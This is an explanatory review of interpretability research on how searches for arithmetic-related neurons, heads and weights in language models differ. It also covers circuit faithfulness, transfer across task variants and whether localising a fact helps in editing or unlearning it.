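### What each comparison cancels out

Comparing 86 + 15 with 86 + 16 can't find neurons that detect the plus sign, since both prompts contain one. For the same reason, it misses neurons that respond to the 86 or that prepare the model to answer with a number.

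Even part of the calculation can cancel out when the two results are close. The results here are 101 and 102, so a heuristic neuron for results between 90 and 110 should be about equally active for both, while one for even results should be more active for 102. Nikankin and colleagues replaced each calculation with a random one, which usually changes the size of the result too, so their search was more likely to find neurons that respond to size.

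The same effect helps explain an odd result in Han and colleagues' study. Disabling the top neurons for language tasks lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 points, but on the three kinds of reasoning by less than 0.5 points, even though a model has to read a physics question to answer it. The language pairs differ in details such as "the key is" and "the keys are", so the search finds neurons that distinguish singular from plural rather than everything that reading requires.

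MathNeuro doesn't use paired prompts, so the numerals, dollar signs and equations in GSM8K don't cancel out. It does subtract the weights for understanding English sentences, because they rank high on both math and non-math text.

The reading and general-knowledge scores collapsed only when Christ and colleagues skipped the subtraction, so that damage must involve the weights the subtraction removes. Word problems need many of those weights too, because a model that can't answer questions about a passage has little chance of solving one.

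### A model with eight parts

The studies are looking for three different sets of components:

- components used for a concept, which affect the answer when a number or an operation changes
- components needed for a task, whose removal lowers the model's score
- components specific to a task, which that task needs but a chosen set of other tasks doesn't

The components specific to a task are always among those the task needs, and their number can only shrink as researchers add comparison tasks. A model can also use a component without needing it, if another component does the same job when the first is removed.

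Imagine a model with eight parts and no backups. Seven of them do something useful for word problems, and the eighth responds to dollar signs but has no effect on the answer. The reading test in this example contains no numbers, and its answers are full sentences. An idealised version of each search would find these parts:

| Part | Change a number in a sum | Change the operation in a sum | Remove each part and test word problems | Subtract parts active on the reading test |
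|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads sentences | | | Yes | |
| Reads numerals | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Recognises plus and minus signs | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chooses the operation from a story | | | Yes | Yes |
| Calculates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writes sentences | | | Yes | |
| Puts the answer in the required form | | | Yes | Yes |
| Responds to dollar signs | | | | Yes |

The search that changes a number finds two parts, and the search that removes parts one at a time finds seven, including those two. The Jaccard overlap between the two lists is only 2/7, or 0.29. So a low overlap between a search on sums and a search on word problems doesn't mean the model calculates differently in the two settings.

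The usual tests can also make both lists look more complete than they are. Suppose a researcher keeps only the two parts found by changing a number, and gives the others their activations from "23 + 41 =". The model still answers 68 to "23 + 45 =", because the part that recognises signs detects a plus in both prompts. The two parts seem sufficient only because the replacement activations also carry the information that the sign is a plus. The same problem applies to real circuits. When Rai and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 0.92 for their addition circuit, they gave the rest of the model activations from unrelated sums such as "27 + 13 =", which also contain a plus sign.

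Deleting the six parts found by subtraction has a different weakness. The model then fails every word problem and still passes the reading test, but deleting only the part that puts the answer in the required form would have the same effect on the scores. The test therefore shows that the list contains something word problems need, but it can't show that they need everything on the list, and they don't need the dollar-sign part.

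The choice of comparison text matters just as much. If the reading passages were full of dates, the subtraction would also remove the part that reads numerals. If the researchers instead subtracted the parts active on bare sums, they would be left with the parts that read and write sentences, choose the operation, format the answer and respond to dollar signs. This would search directly for what word problems need beyond sums, but none of the studies in the first table did it.

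In real models, one weight can help with both reading and calculation, in which case subtracting the reading weights also removes some of the weights used for calculation. MathNeuro also works from activity alone, so it only approximates which weights are specific to mathematics.

### How far the claim holds

Christ and colleagues are right that the earlier studies did not find every component that overall mathematical performance depends on. In the eight-part model, for example, no change to a bare sum would reveal the part that chooses an operation from a story.

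A search on sums can still find some of the components that are critical for performance, because a model that can't calculate will fail most word problems, however well it reads them. In LLaMA2-7B, the six heads that Zhang and colleagues found with both simple calculations and GSM8K mattered about equally for the two tasks. The same component can "process concepts" and be "critical for performance", so the contrast between the two kinds is too sharp.

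MathNeuro doesn't find all the components needed for mathematics either, because it is designed to exclude those also needed for reading. Its results are closest to the task-specific set, and they depend on the choice of comparison text.

The damage extended to mathematics tests not used in the search, including MathQA, a set of multiple-choice word problems, so the weights are unlikely to reflect quirks of GSM8K. They could still reflect features that nearly all mathematics tests share. In the eight-part model, for example, removing only the part that reads numerals would lower the score on every test that contains numbers.

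### When one circuit combines several mechanisms

The example so far applies to a model that solves all word problems with the same parts. If a model uses different parts for different problems, a search on a varied benchmark can combine several mechanisms into one list.

For example, Rai and colleagues found a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a mixture of sums and entity-binding questions (which object is in which box). This mixed circuit scored 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on boxes, although the circuits found for each task separately did not work for the other task. Of its connections, 28% also appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the one for sums, 55% only in the one for boxes, and 2% in neither.

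A search on a mixture can also miss one of the mechanisms. Using a cruder form of attribution patching on the same mixture, the researchers found a circuit that scored 0.71 on sums but only 0.08 on boxes. An overall score may not reveal such a gap if one kind of problem is rare. For example, on a benchmark with nine sums for every box question, a circuit that scored 0.92 on sums and 0.08 on boxes would average about 0.84, above the usual target of 0.8.

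Mechanisms can differ within a single task too. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the number of items or the vocabulary. They then tested whether a circuit found on one variant did as well on another as that variant's own circuit, allowing for random variation between test prompts. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
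|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name in a sentence | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of the failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit for the eighth box scored 0.93 on those questions.

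Addition did much better, and even better than the table suggests. In the two pairs with a one-way failure, the shortfall was only about 0.03, which counted as a failure because the addition scores varied so little between samples of prompts. The circuits for "10 + 50 =" and "10 + 30 + 20 =" were interchangeable. Either one scored 0.93 on the shorter sums and 0.90 on the longer ones.

Yet the Jaccard overlap between those two circuits was only 0.36, compared with 0.58 for circuits from two halves of the same set of prompts. Two circuits can therefore each perform the other's task while sharing only about half of their connections. This evidence comes from only five addition pairs in one model, and none of the variants was a story.

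GSM8K problems vary far more than these additions do, differing in the number of steps, the order of the quantities and the operations needed. They also require the model to keep track of which number belongs to whom, a task similar to the box questions, where circuits often failed to transfer. A single list of components from GSM8K could easily combine some that no single problem uses together.

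Adding up scores over all the problems, as MathNeuro does, also favours components that every problem uses a little. Suppose a weight matters mainly for percentages, and its input has a norm of 10 on the 5% of problems that involve them and 1 on the rest. The average norm is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45. A weight of the same size with an input norm of 2 on every problem ranks higher, even if it only helps to read numerals. The search could miss the percentage weight even though percentage problems depend on it.

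Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching, according to which connections matter for each prompt. This separated whole tasks cleanly, and it separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. The researchers tested the method only on short prompts with one-token answers, so it might not work for solutions with many steps.

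### Finding a component and editing it

Researchers often locate a component so that they can edit it and change what the model does. However, an influential study of facts found little connection between where a search locates a fact and how well editing the model there works.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to study where GPT-J stores 652 facts. For example, to trace where the model stores the location of the Space Needle, they added random noise to the vectors for the tower's name, which lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP blocks and measured how much of the probability returned.

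They also edited each fact by rewriting the weights of one MLP so that the model would give a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

edit score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.91 scores 0.9, because it achieves 0.81 of the possible 0.9 increase. Layers with larger tracing effects did not have higher edit scores, as they should have if models were easiest to edit where tracing locates a fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

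The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because the last layer probably accounts for much of the variation. The average edit score was above 0.96 at every other layer tested. But the main result also held for other editing methods. Across several versions of the experiment, including erasing a fact and reinforcing it, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has gathered at others. They still think tracing shows where a model carries a fact, but not necessarily where best to change it. They tested only short English prompts about facts, in two models with at most 6 billion weights, so the result may not apply to arithmetic.

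In the later paper *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that tracing effects on the output is a poor guide to editing. They argue that it favours components that extract and format the answers for many different facts. They looked instead for the MLP layers that first add information about a fact, such as an athlete's sport, to the residual stream. When they fine-tuned only those layers, the edits held up better in multiple-choice questions and after retraining on half of the original facts. Searches on sums face a similar difficulty, because some of the late neurons that affect the answer may only convert an existing result into logits.

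In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked whether a successful edit shows that the location was right. They used probes to choose 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in Alpaca-7B, that seemed to represent truthfulness. A simple edit to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while editing random heads this way worked much worse. But when the researchers optimised the edit for each set of heads, random sets often worked just as well as the chosen one, and both came close to fine-tuning across all the heads. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads were each enough on their own.

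This weakens the case for locating a skill by fine-tuning selected arithmetic heads or by scaling weights until calculation errors disappear. The selected components may just be convenient places to intervene. Deletion is less open to this objection because it adds nothing to the model and because random deletions harmed mathematical performance much less than targeted ones.

Where researchers locate a fact can also depend on how they word the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes tracing the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording. This is only one fact, and the results tended to fall in the same broad region of the model, but editing a single layer requires a more precise location.

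Recent results on localised training are mixed as well. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compares training only the parts of an AI agent that a search had located with training all its layers, using the same human corrections. Across five model families, it finds no general rule for when the limited training is better.

One obstacle is that researchers rarely know the true location of anything in a model. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) created known locations by training models with 1 and 7 billion weights to memorise invented people's personal details, letting the details of each group of people change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. It then tested methods for removing some of the details, scoring each by how well its changes picked out the right weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the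 best existing method scored only 0.515, although it suppressed the addresses well.

A simple method that was given the location of the right weights in advance scored 0.915. Later retraining also recovered the fewest email addresses after this method was used, though the best existing method did equally well for numerical details such as phone numbers. Precise editing can therefore help when the information is confined to known weights, but Boglioni and colleagues caution that ordinary training may not confine it in this way.

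The same design could test searches for arithmetic. Researchers could teach a model an invented operation by training only a known set of weights, then include the operation in both bare calculations and word problems. They could count how many of those weights each kind of search finds.
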